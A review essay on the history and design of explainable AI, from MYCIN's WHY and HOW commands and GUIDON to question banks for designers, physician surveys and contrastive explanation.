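# Explainable AI since the expert systems: what people, programs and human-machine dialogue each need from an explanation

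## What an explanation is, and who or what reads it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research concerned with why a system reached a conclusion, asked a question, recommended a drug or refused a request. The abbreviation spread after 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme under that name. The work is much older. Some programs could already explain their conclusions in the 1970s, and Preece (2018) argues in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that the fundamental problems are far from new.

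Chaput, Cordier and Mille (2021), in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?*, imagine a bank whose risk model rejects a loan applicant and produces the explanation that she would have got the loan with a salary of 1500 instead of 1200. That may be nearly enough for the applicant, because the explanation concerns one familiar thing, her salary, and gives her a number to aim for.

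Suppose the bank also runs an auditing program that checks every night that no decision broke the lending rules. One sentence about a salary is almost useless for this. For every application that day, the program needs all the inputs the model used, the version of the rules in force, the threshold and the result, each in a fixed place and format. A loan officer sitting at a screen with the applicant has different needs. He knows she starts a better-paid job in March, so he wants to try the new salary, then ask about a smaller loan, then go back to the salary, without re-entering the case. If the bank has her present salary wrong, he also needs a way to correct it.

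The applicant, the program and the officer are all readers of the explanation, because each receives it and has to use it. Technical papers often call such a reader an "explainee". Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, sort readers into five classes, all made up of people: users, developers, deployers, regulators and those affected by a decision. The loan officer is a user and the applicant is an affected party, though one person can belong to several classes. Fettke, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *XABPs*, a paper on automated business processes, also count software as a reader: the system itself, other systems connected to it, and AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

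### The basic terms

An expert system is a program that reasons with knowledge written down from human specialists, usually as if-then rules such as "if the salary is below 1500, refuse the loan". *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual parts as a store of rules, a component that applies them to the facts of a case, and an interface through which the user can ask questions. Such a program can easily keep a trace, which is a record of the steps it took to reach a result. For an applicant with a salary of 1200, the trace would show that the program found the salary to be below 1500 and therefore refused the loan. The term "trace" now also covers the log of an AI agent's actions and the step-by-step text written by a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem before answering.

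The trace shows that the program applied the rule, but not why the line falls at 1500, which an applicant might well ask next. Answering her would require a justification, meaning the reason a rule or step is sound. Early expert systems mostly lacked justifications because a rule runs just as well without a recorded reason. The field uses these terms inconsistently. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, states in one place that the first systems could not justify their inferences, and in another that they showed users the justification but not the explanation.

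Lawyers use "explanation" in a stronger sense. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives an example of an explanation of a credit model's output, in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. That figure may be accurate, but whether a bank may hold an applicant's age against her is a question of law, which more detail about the model will not settle.

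Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system actually computed; many papers call it faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The two come apart easily, sometimes in print. Fettke and colleagues show a sample explanation in which an agent built on a language model gives a supplier 4.05 points out of 10, below the pass mark of 5, and adds that better compliance with technical standards would raise the total to 6.3. This reads well. But the agent's instructions give compliance a quarter of the weight, and the supplier already has 3 points out of 10 for it. Full marks would add 1.75 and bring the total to 5.8. Few human readers would notice, since the supplier passes either way, whereas a program with access to the weights would find the error at once. (The sample is there to illustrate a format, not to report a tested scoring method.)

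Making a model's explanations more plausible does not reliably improve their fidelity. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments with training methods meant to make a model's explanations point to the right evidence. Two of the methods could improve fidelity, but less consistently than plausibility. Another could make models more robust against misleading shortcuts in the data while fidelity fell. Developers therefore need to measure fidelity separately. Even a high fidelity score does not guarantee good reasoning, because an explanation can accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

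Fidelity is a matter of degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a study of text descriptions of a language model's internal activity, treats it this way, following a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. In one of the study's examples, a description of the model deciding to soften bad news is highly plausible but may still be wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. An applicant could receive an accurate, convincing reason and still not know what to do next.

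Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check an explanation, so it can vary from reader to reader. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assumes a human reader and counts reasoning as legible if the user can follow it in the language of the original question, even when the reasoning is confused or leads nowhere. The paper uses a separate score, called coverage, for whether all the necessary steps are present.

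Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a weaker language model as the reader instead. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models, gave small models progressively longer opening portions of a trace, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve, came eleventh on this test. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, which should suit a person with little time, but came seventh. The paper's summary that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and the overall correlation between the two is a weak −0.39. Still, a trace that greatly helps the model that wrote it can evidently be of little help to a weaker reader.

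A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which, as Preece remarks, are unlikely to inform anyone. The usual recourse is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards because the system has no readable account of its own. Preece points out that the builders of expert systems did not need this category, since they thought they could make the whole system transparent. He also repeats an observation by Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, that people mostly explain their own decisions post hoc too.

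The last basic term is "mental model", a person's working idea of how a system behaves. The applicant will form one with or without help, and it may be wrong. In Chaput and colleagues' story, she hears about the 1500 and concludes that she is too poor to borrow.

### Humans, machines and the exchange between them

Chaput and colleagues discuss explanation for humans, explanation for machines and human-machine interaction, the three parts of their paper's title. On explanation for humans, they draw on philosophy and on the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who holds that explaining is a continuous activity, often triggered by surprise, and that people do part of it for themselves. On explanation for machines, they consider what each branch of AI could contribute. Expert systems can show their reasoning, but physicians who used them could not add their own knowledge of the case. Learned models need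 an extra method to explain them, and nobody can guarantee that the resulting explanation matches the model. A network of simple household devices is hard to explain because of the interactions between devices, so explaining any one device leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. On human-machine interaction, they propose that users and the system should build the explanation together, in a dialogue where each can correct the other. They offer this as a research programme, without a working system or experiment to support it.

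Their middle heading, "For machines", covers what different kinds of AI can bring to an explanation, always for a human reader, though the words more naturally suggest an explanation that software reads. In *Not just for humans* (2020), Omicini argues that software agents should be able to explain themselves first of all to other agents. His example is a legal system in which some agents are neural networks trained on past cases and others reason by logic from the text of the law. They have to understand one another well enough to agree on a proposal before any human decision maker sees it. To include such readers, he defines explaining as only the explainer's act of re-expressing something in a different form, and treats the reader's understanding as a separate matter.

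Preece reports a definition by Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in which a model is interpretable to the extent that it improves the performance of whoever or whatever receives its output. The recipient may be a person, who gets a list of decision rules, or another model, which gets numerical weights. This definition is the more useful one for explanation for machines because it includes programs as readers with their own requirements, such as a program that checks a result, looks for a fault or learns from an example. The sense in Chaput and colleagues distinguishes only between different suppliers of explanations to people.

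A person needs an explanation that is selective and uses familiar concepts. According to Confalonieri and colleagues' summary of the social science findings that Tim Miller gathered in 2019, people want to know why one thing happened and not another, and they expect one or two causes, not all of them. Saying too much can do harm because, as Mueller and colleagues note, explaining what a listener already understands may suggest to her that she has not understood it. But an explanation can also leave out too much. Confalonieri and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, which found that completeness mattered more than strict accuracy for users' mental models, and that oversimplifying an explanation reduced users' trust in it.

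A program needs an explanation that is complete and written in a fixed syntax. An ordinary auditing program has only the fields it is given, so it can't fill a gap the way the applicant can from what she knows about banks and salaries. Agents built in different ways also store information in different internal forms, so Beaumont, Yan and Collier, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, propose an ontology, an agreed set of concepts and terms, for the explanations agents exchange. The distinction between human and program readers is less sharp for language models, which are programs that can read ordinary prose. This ability can help in an audit, but a model that guesses at a missing figure is worse than a program that stops and reports the gap.

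In an exchange, the system must keep track of what has been said, and the system and its users must be able to correct each other. When the loan officer asks "and with the new job?", the question makes sense only given the previous one. Johanna Moore and William Swartout, two expert-systems researchers quoted by Mueller and colleagues, insisted in 1988 that a system must interpret follow-up questions in the context of the dialogue so far. The applicant must also be able to learn that she has misread the refusal, and the officer must be able to replace a wrong salary.

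### From 1970 to 2026

In 1970 Jaime Carbonell's tutoring program SCHOLAR conversed with its students, and later in the decade MYCIN, a medical expert system, could show the rules behind its advice. By the mid-1980s researchers had concluded that showing the rules was not enough, and a second generation of systems added justifications, models of the user and answers to follow-up questions. Then expert systems fell out of favour, and from the early 1990s to the early 2010s explanation research went through what Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter", although work continued on tutoring programs and on systems that reason from past cases. Explanation research revived in the mid-2010s, when neural networks were widely used and even their developers often could not tell how they worked; the DARPA programme followed in 2016. Research on language models moved from highlighting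 the important words of an input towards explanations in free text, and from 2022 towards chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By 2025 AI agents were both giving and receiving explanations, as in the business processes of Fettke and colleagues. In 2026 researchers were examining text descriptions of models' internal activity, and *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) presented a method that turns an agent's trace into a structured report and a short narrative for end users. Earlier work on such traces had mostly been aimed at developers.

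## Finding out which questions the explanation must answer

The applicant, the auditing program and the loan officer each need different information about the same refused loan, so a designer has to begin by listing the readers and the questions the explanation must answer for each. The builders of MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, also began with the questions. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues say the first step is to decide which basic types of question the system should answer, because that decision directly affects how programmers build the explanation facility.

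### Lists of questions, from MYCIN to household robots

Their own list has nine types. A user should be able to find out:

- how the system made a decision
- how it used a piece of information
- what it decided about some smaller problem along the way
- why it left a piece of information unused
- why it failed to reach a decision
- why it needed a piece of information
- why it could do without one
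- how it is going to find something out (during a consultation)
- what it is doing at the moment (also during a consultation)

Three of the nine concern something that did not happen. For example, a physician could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN replied that its one rule for identifying streptococcus required a round organism, and that this organism was rod-shaped. To answer such questions, the program needed a record of the rules that had failed as well as those that had worked.

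Scott and colleagues tried to anticipate every type of question, but their list omits the question of why a rule is sound. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give an example of the problem this causes in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*. MYCIN recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug for certain serious infections. It could display the rule behind this advice, but the rule did not mention that the two drugs work better in combination, which is the whole reason for prescribing both.

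Specialists supplied MYCIN's rules, so nobody had to ask what data it had learned from. With learned models that question is natural, and *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) includes it in a question bank for designers, which has nine categories. Three cover the system's input (mainly its training data), its output and its performance. "How" covers the overall logic, while "why" and "why not" cover a single result. The remaining three cover changes to the case: what would happen if it were different, what would have to change to get another result, and how much could change without affecting the result. The loan applicant who is told that a salary of 1500 would have been enough has received a counterfactual explanation, which answers the second of these three questions.

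Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of questions that the explanation techniques available at the time could answer. Then they interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM and collected 170 questions that users of those products ask. The bank already covered 124 of these. They set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and used the rest to add new entries, such as how the system will change over time or what a technical term means. The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top and performance questions at the bottom. They mentioned only three questions about hypothetical changes.

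Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these designers were speaking for their users. For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) studied users directly. They watched 12 art historians search museum collections with an AI image-retrieval tool, each for about 25 minutes and on a task from the historian's own research. They asked the historians to think aloud but didn't prompt them to request explanations. The researchers had to add 11 questions to the bank, including what a particular button does, which museum a picture comes from and who is responsible for the system. They also spent a lot of time telling the existing questions apart, because the same remark often matched both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They include questions that could be seen as about usability rather than explanation, such as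 the one about a button, because they hold that a need counts whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. This seems right for a list meant to record needs.

The largest recent list concerns household robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots cooking, cleaning and folding clothes, and asked which questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. They sorted the resulting 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The most common category, at 21.4 per cent, was details of the task, such as which ingredients went into the salad. Next came questions about what else the robot could do (12.6 per cent) and requests for the robot to assess its own work (10.7 per cent). Why-questions, the main subject of explanation research, made up 9.8 per cent.

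Participants also rated how important each question was to them. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle trouble and make sure it was doing the job correctly, though only 6.1 per cent of the questions were of this kind. A designer who went by frequency alone would have ranked them near the bottom. Novices devoted more of their questions to simple facts, while people who knew robots better asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions.

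So "why" comes near the top of one list and near the bottom of another. Part of the difference must come from the products, since many of the IBM systems gave a score or a recommendation that somebody had to act on, whereas a robot that has folded a shirt leaves little to dispute. The videos probably matter too. Most of the robots in them succeeded, and *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that lay users who generally trust a household robot will mostly ask for an explanation when its behaviour surprises them. For *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), Molaei, Robert and Banovic showed 17 people videos of rides in what they said was a self-driving car. Four of the six rides contained a crash or a near-crash. The participants asked more than 300 questions, and some contested the car's decisions.

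A reader's questions depend on when they are asked as well as on the reader's role. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed saw questions about training data mostly when people were first deciding whether to use a system, and "why" questions when it later produced something unexpected. A doctor could ask about the training data before adopting a system, then ask why it gave a surprising result a month later.

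Developers now build systems from such lists. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) base the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation on users' questions, and provide a guide that matches types of question to techniques. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) rates a system partly by the sorts of question it can answer. In *SimXAI* (2026), a conversational system, a language model responds to the user's question by calling one of 11 functions based on the question bank. One function retrieves the prediction and the other ten answer explanatory questions. Developers can add functions for requests that these don't cover.

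### What 146 physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, asked the more basic question of what physicians would demand of a computer consultant. Edward Shortliffe was one of MYCIN's builders. The researchers sent a questionnaire to everyone who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 of the physicians, or 90 per cent, filled it in. For comparison, they also drew a random sample, balanced by specialty, of 57 Stanford medical faculty and 92 affiliated physicians practising nearby. Of these 149, 61 replied (41 per cent), bringing the total to 146 respondents. Almost half of them reported no experience with computers.

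Fifteen of the statements described what a consultation program should be able to do. Physicians rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from −2 to +2.

| The program should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 | 0.81 |
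| show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| show common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

No statement in the survey made physicians choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better, so the survey does not show that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice even if it is impressively accurate. This may be true, but they did not measure it. The statement about diagnosis contains the word "never", and a physician who does not expect perfection may still insist on a program that is right nineteen times out of twenty.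 The standard deviation of 1.31 also means that some physicians did want a program that never got a diagnosis wrong.

The order of the demands seems reliable for the people surveyed. It was almost the same among 29 non-physicians who attended the course, and the researchers found no differences on these items between specialties, age groups or levels of computing experience. It is less clear how far the order applies beyond Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, since nearly all their respondents were academics or had academic affiliations. On the next page they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey, but their earlier caution is more justified.

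What people say they want from an explanation also depends on what they know is possible. When half the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course, the average rating of their demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, though the order of the demands did not change. This may also explain why the IBM interviews produced only three questions about hypothetical changes. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, so users had little occasion to ask for them.

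Designers can learn from a survey of what physicians want that explanation is worth building, but not which questions physicians will ask the finished program, or whether they will ask any. MYCIN's builders found that although physicians could get a summary of several reasoning steps by adding a number to the WHY command, hardly any did. Wallis and Shortliffe attributed this to users having to specify the level of detail themselves.

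### What Miller took from the social sciences

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. This is the computer scientist Tim Miller, not the Miller of the question bank. His most important finding is that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only the first. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil".

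The right explanation for the refused loan depends on the foil. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the answer is that her salary is below 1500. If she means "when it approved my brother", the answer is that he earns 1600. If she means "when it approved me last year", her salary may be irrelevant, because the bank has since raised the limit. The decision is the same in all three cases, but a true answer to one question would not help her if she meant another.

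A contrastive question should also be easier to answer, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. How much easier depends on the foil. Miller's running example is a program that classifies arthropods by legs, stinger, eyes, compound eyes and wings. In his simplified table, a beetle differs from a fly only in the number of eyes, so there is only one reason to give. A spider differs from a beetle in four of the five features, so the contrast alone doesn't explain why the program in his sample dialogue mentions only the legs.

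Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber do not accept that every why-question has a foil. They think people often ask out of curiosity, and then want the unbroken chain of causes. In practice, people also tend to leave the foil unstated. Only 28 per cent of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected contained one. A robot asked why it packed an orange could guess the foil from the other fruit on the table, but it might guess wrong. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do that too.

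Miller defines an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and his paper does not cover accounts of what happened. That limit is reasonable for a review, but a robot builder who adopted it would leave the most common questions in the 2025 list unanswered.

Miller's second finding is that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes from a possibly endless set, and that they choose those causes with certain biases. One of the IBM designers, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that a manager wants the cause that determines what to do next. The manager can do nothing about bad weather that is delaying a shipment, but a smaller hold-up may need only a phone call. Selecting causes this way is useful, but selection also has dangers. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way.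 This would trade fidelity for plausibility, and the person receiving the explanation would be unable to tell. Another designer pointed out that a user who wants to guard against her own bias needs the evidence on both sides.

Miller adds that probabilities convince people less than causes do. A designer in the IBM study similarly complained that nobody goes around saying how confident they are, and called a confidence figure of 67 per cent "stupid and hard to use". Yet in Miller's own dialogue, when the program is asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". That statistic is most or all of what causes a learned model to give its answer.

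Finally, Miller treats explanation as social. The explainer adapts what she says to what she thinks the other person already believes, and the other person can ask follow-up questions. From his review, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) highlights the psychologist Denis Hilton's model of explanation as conversation, in which a good explanation must be relevant to the focus of the question. In the arthropod dialogue, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that its job is only to classify arthropods. No designer would think to put that in a standard explanation, but this user needs it. Conversation takes time, however. A designer of a medical imaging system told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted, and that every added explanation worked against this.

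### One causal chain for a novice and an expert

Wallis and Shortliffe had already tried to adapt explanations to the listener in 1981. Their prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of causes and effects. The person building the network scored every concept for complexity and for importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

The program then chose which steps of a causal chain to mention. It included a concept if its complexity lay between the user's expertise and a ceiling normally two points above that expertise. It also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, whatever its complexity. It always included the first and last concepts in the chain, and when it left out steps, it linked the remaining concepts directly.

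A later version of the paper, *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, works through the question of how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. The full causal chain has eight concepts and involves osteoclasts, which are cells that break down bone, and cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
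| Overactive parathyroid | 3 | 8 | shown | shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | omitted | omitted |
| More active osteoclasts | 8 | 1 | omitted | shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | omitted | shown |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | shown | shown |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | omitted | shown |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | omitted | omitted |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | shown | shown |

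A novice at level 3 has a range of 3 to 5, so she reads only that the overactive gland causes too much calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the upper limit rises to 7, and the explanation adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. A user at level 6 has a range of 6 to 8. Calcium in the blood is too simple for that range, but its importance of 8 is just high enough to keep it in the explanation.

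At level 7 it would disappear, along with bone breakdown, and the answer would go straight from osteoclasts to urine. A specialist could probably fill in the missing steps, but Wallis and Shortliffe report no trial with users, so it is unclear whether she would want to. The system builder also had to set all the scores by hand, and a single number for expertise is crude, because a surgeon may be expert at removing kidney stones and have forgotten her biochemistry. They recognized this and suggested separate ratings for different parts of the subject, which the program would correct as the user asked questions, but their prototype concentrated on the simpler case. The method has a clear advantage over writing one fixed text for beginners and another for experts, because the program derives every version from the same chain.

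### Mistakes designers make at this step

The best-known mistake is for designers to treat themselves as the typical user. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues call this "inmates running the asylum", a phrase adapted from the software designer Alan Cooper. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation will help someone who doesn't. In a small sample of papers on explainable AI, Miller and his colleagues found that researchers seldom drew on social science and so relied on their own intuition. Molaei and colleagues similarly object that even when tools offer "why", "how" and "what" answers, experts still choose the questions for passengers and may distort what the passengers meant.

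It is also a mistake to begin with the technique. Liao and colleagues did so deliberately, to find out where existing techniques fell short, and then looked for questions that didn't fit those techniques. A product team that skips this second step will wrongly conclude that its users need only what its software can produce.

Even a sound explanation can mislead if readers take it to answer a question that it doesn't address. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studied this with an AI system that scores applicants. Participants saw explanations of one applicant's score and had to say, among other things, whether raising a certain value would push the score up or down, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. Some explanations lacked the information needed to answer some of the questions. If a bank tells an applicant only that her salary counted most against her, she may think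 she knows how much more she has to earn, which the explanation doesn't tell her.

Interviews and surveys reach only people, and every list described here consists of questions that people ask. The bank's auditing program also needs information from an explanation, and a designer can work out what it needs from the checks it performs. A designer who has spoken only to applicants and loan officers may never think to store the version of the rules.

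## Keeping a record that people can question: expert systems from 1973 to 1992

Once designers know what readers will ask, they have to decide what the system must record to answer. MYCIN's builders came to this problem through debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a look back at the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command named RULE to help him debug the program. If he typed it when MYCIN asked a question, the program printed the LISP code for the rule it was working on. The researchers later realized that a physician could use the same information in English, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the English version of the current rule was the only explanation the program could give.

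In the same year Gorry, who worked on medical programs at MIT, published an essay that greatly influenced the group. He argued that a program must show experts the steps and facts behind a deduction so that the experts can correct them, and that users must be able to find out easily what the program knows about a subject. The RULE command showed only one step. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY, which users could repeat to follow the reasoning up to its ultimate goal, and added HOW for following it down. He was also starting work on TEIRESIAS, a tool for correcting rules. Carli Scott expanded Shortliffe's facility for answering typed questions after a consultation.

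### How WHY and HOW worked

MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the facts needed to reach it. To identify an organism, for example, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned identity and tested their conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, such as the organism's category, finding that fact became a new goal. MYCIN pursued each goal by asking the physician, trying further rules, or both. Every question it asked therefore came from a rule, so printing the current rule showed the user why MYCIN was asking.

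Few medical rules hold without exception, so each rule's conclusion had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the rule would support the conclusion if its conditions definitely held. MYCIN's English translations described 0.8 as strongly suggestive evidence and 0.1 as weakly suggestive. To calculate how strongly a rule supported its conclusion in a particular case, the program multiplied the certainty factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, the combined certainty was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so two rules of strength 0.5 gave 0.75.

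MYCIN produced its English from templates. Scott and colleagues explain that its developers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with a phrase containing blanks for the program to fill. Rule 009, for example, gives evidence of 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round. The program also used templates to identify what each part of a rule meant. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, it searched the rules about identity for those with *Neisseria* in the slot for the value. Developers could add rules without writing explanations for them if they used the same functions.

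The templates made the rules readable, but MYCIN also needed a record of each consultation, which it kept in a "history tree". Every node in the tree was a goal, and it showed whether MYCIN had asked the physician, which rules it had tried, whether each had succeeded and why any had failed. When testing a rule led to a new goal, MYCIN placed that goal below the one the rule served. It could then answer WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down.

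In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN first states its interpretation of the question, because WHY could mean several things, and then answers that the information will help to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and evidence of 0.1 that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

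When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it needs the category to identify the organism. Under Rule 003, if the culture came from a sterile source, such as blood, the program compares the organism with the members of its category. Any member with the same response to air becomes a candidate, with a certainty factor of 0.9.

Each line of an answer had a number, so the physician could ask about one of the facts MYCIN had relied on. Typing HOW 1.3 asked how MYCIN knew that the organism was facultative. Rule 027 had given evidence of 0.8 for this and 0.2 for the alternative, that the organism could not grow with oxygen present. When the physician typed HOW 1.1 to ask how MYCIN knew that the organism was gram-negative, the program displayed "You said so" and cited the physician's answer to question 11.

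The WHY answer listed the organism being facultative as an established fact, and only the HOW answer showed that the certainty of this fact was 0.8. Rule 037 had its own certainty of 0.8, so if the other conditions were certain, it would support the Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A physician who asked only WHY would have seen only the rule's 0.8.

The published history tree for this consultation also seems to contain an error. It records that Rule 009 failed at its first condition, a gram-negative stain, although the organism was gram-negative. The rule should have failed at its second condition, because the organism was rod-shaped, not round. This is probably a slip in the illustration, but in a working system the same error would have appeared in the explanation.

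After the consultation, physicians could type questions in ordinary English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns using a dictionary of about 1,400 words. When asked how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*, the program cited the physician's own earlier estimate of 0.3 and three rules that raised the total to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. Because these were running totals, a physician would have had to work out that the last rule contributed about 0.42 by itself. In another example, a user asked why MYCIN hadn't applied Rule 112. It answered that this would have been circular, and offered to show the circular reasoning. Rule 112 used the organism's identity to determine its category, but MYCIN needed the category to determine the identity through several other rules.

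MYCIN's explanations covered only what the developers had written as rules. Its procedure for choosing drugs was ordinary LISP code, so William Clancey, then a doctoral student, looked for a way to turn it into rules that the explanation routines could read. The calculations for adjusting doses were too mathematical for rules, so the developers had to adapt that code specially.

### What a student could not learn from the rules

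In 1979 and 1980 the researchers held a seminar on questions that MYCIN had answered badly. Some answers were bad because the program did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to spell out every question in full, or because it misinterpreted the question. The researchers found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. Many other failures occurred because MYCIN lacked the relevant knowledge.

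Clancey had run into this problem with GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a version of a 1983 article, he says the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student, even though the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. He found that the rules lacked three sorts of knowledge, which he called strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. Structure is the set of classes and relations that organize the subject, such as the common and unusual causes of a disease. Support is a rule's justification.

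Clancey's best-known example of missing support is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. MYCIN could print the rule and show where it had applied it, but had no record of the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule therefore rests on a fact about chemistry and on the social fact that people don't want black teeth. A physician who knows this can see when to break the rule, for example when a serious infection might kill the child. The reason doesn't determine the exact age limit, however. Clancey gives it as 7 in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), where he recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why he found the rule so hard to understand.

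A rule about alcoholism shows how strategy could be hidden in the conditions. MYCIN considers two kinds of bacteria if:

- the patient has meningitis
- only circumstantial evidence is available
- the meningitis is bacterial
- the patient is over 17
- the patient is an alcoholic

MYCIN treated all five conditions of the rule alike, but only the last is the medical evidence that the rule is about. The first three set the context and make MYCIN settle certain larger questions before smaller ones. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. If a student asked what being over 17 had to do with meningitis, MYCIN could only repeat that it was a condition of the rule.

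Some of the order in which MYCIN worked had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which the developers had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543), that was because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student who took the order of the questions as a lesson in diagnosis would have been misled, even though the record was accurate.

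Structure was missing too. Nowhere did MYCIN's knowledge base state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule goes straight from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to three bacteria, without mentioning leukopenia, the medical term for a low count. Clancey filled in the steps:

1. A count this low means leukopenia.
2. Leukopenia weakens the immune system.
3. A patient with a weakened immune system is a "compromised host", someone with lowered defences.
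4. Organisms that normally live in the body can then cause an infection.
5. These are mostly bacteria of certain families.
6. The three bacteria in the rule belong to those families.

The chain goes up from a laboratory value to a general idea that students already have, that infection is an attack on a weakened body, and then down to particular bacteria. Clancey argues that people find an explanation satisfying when it reaches such a familiar idea, and that more chemical detail would often not help. He also wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics are compromised hosts and can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

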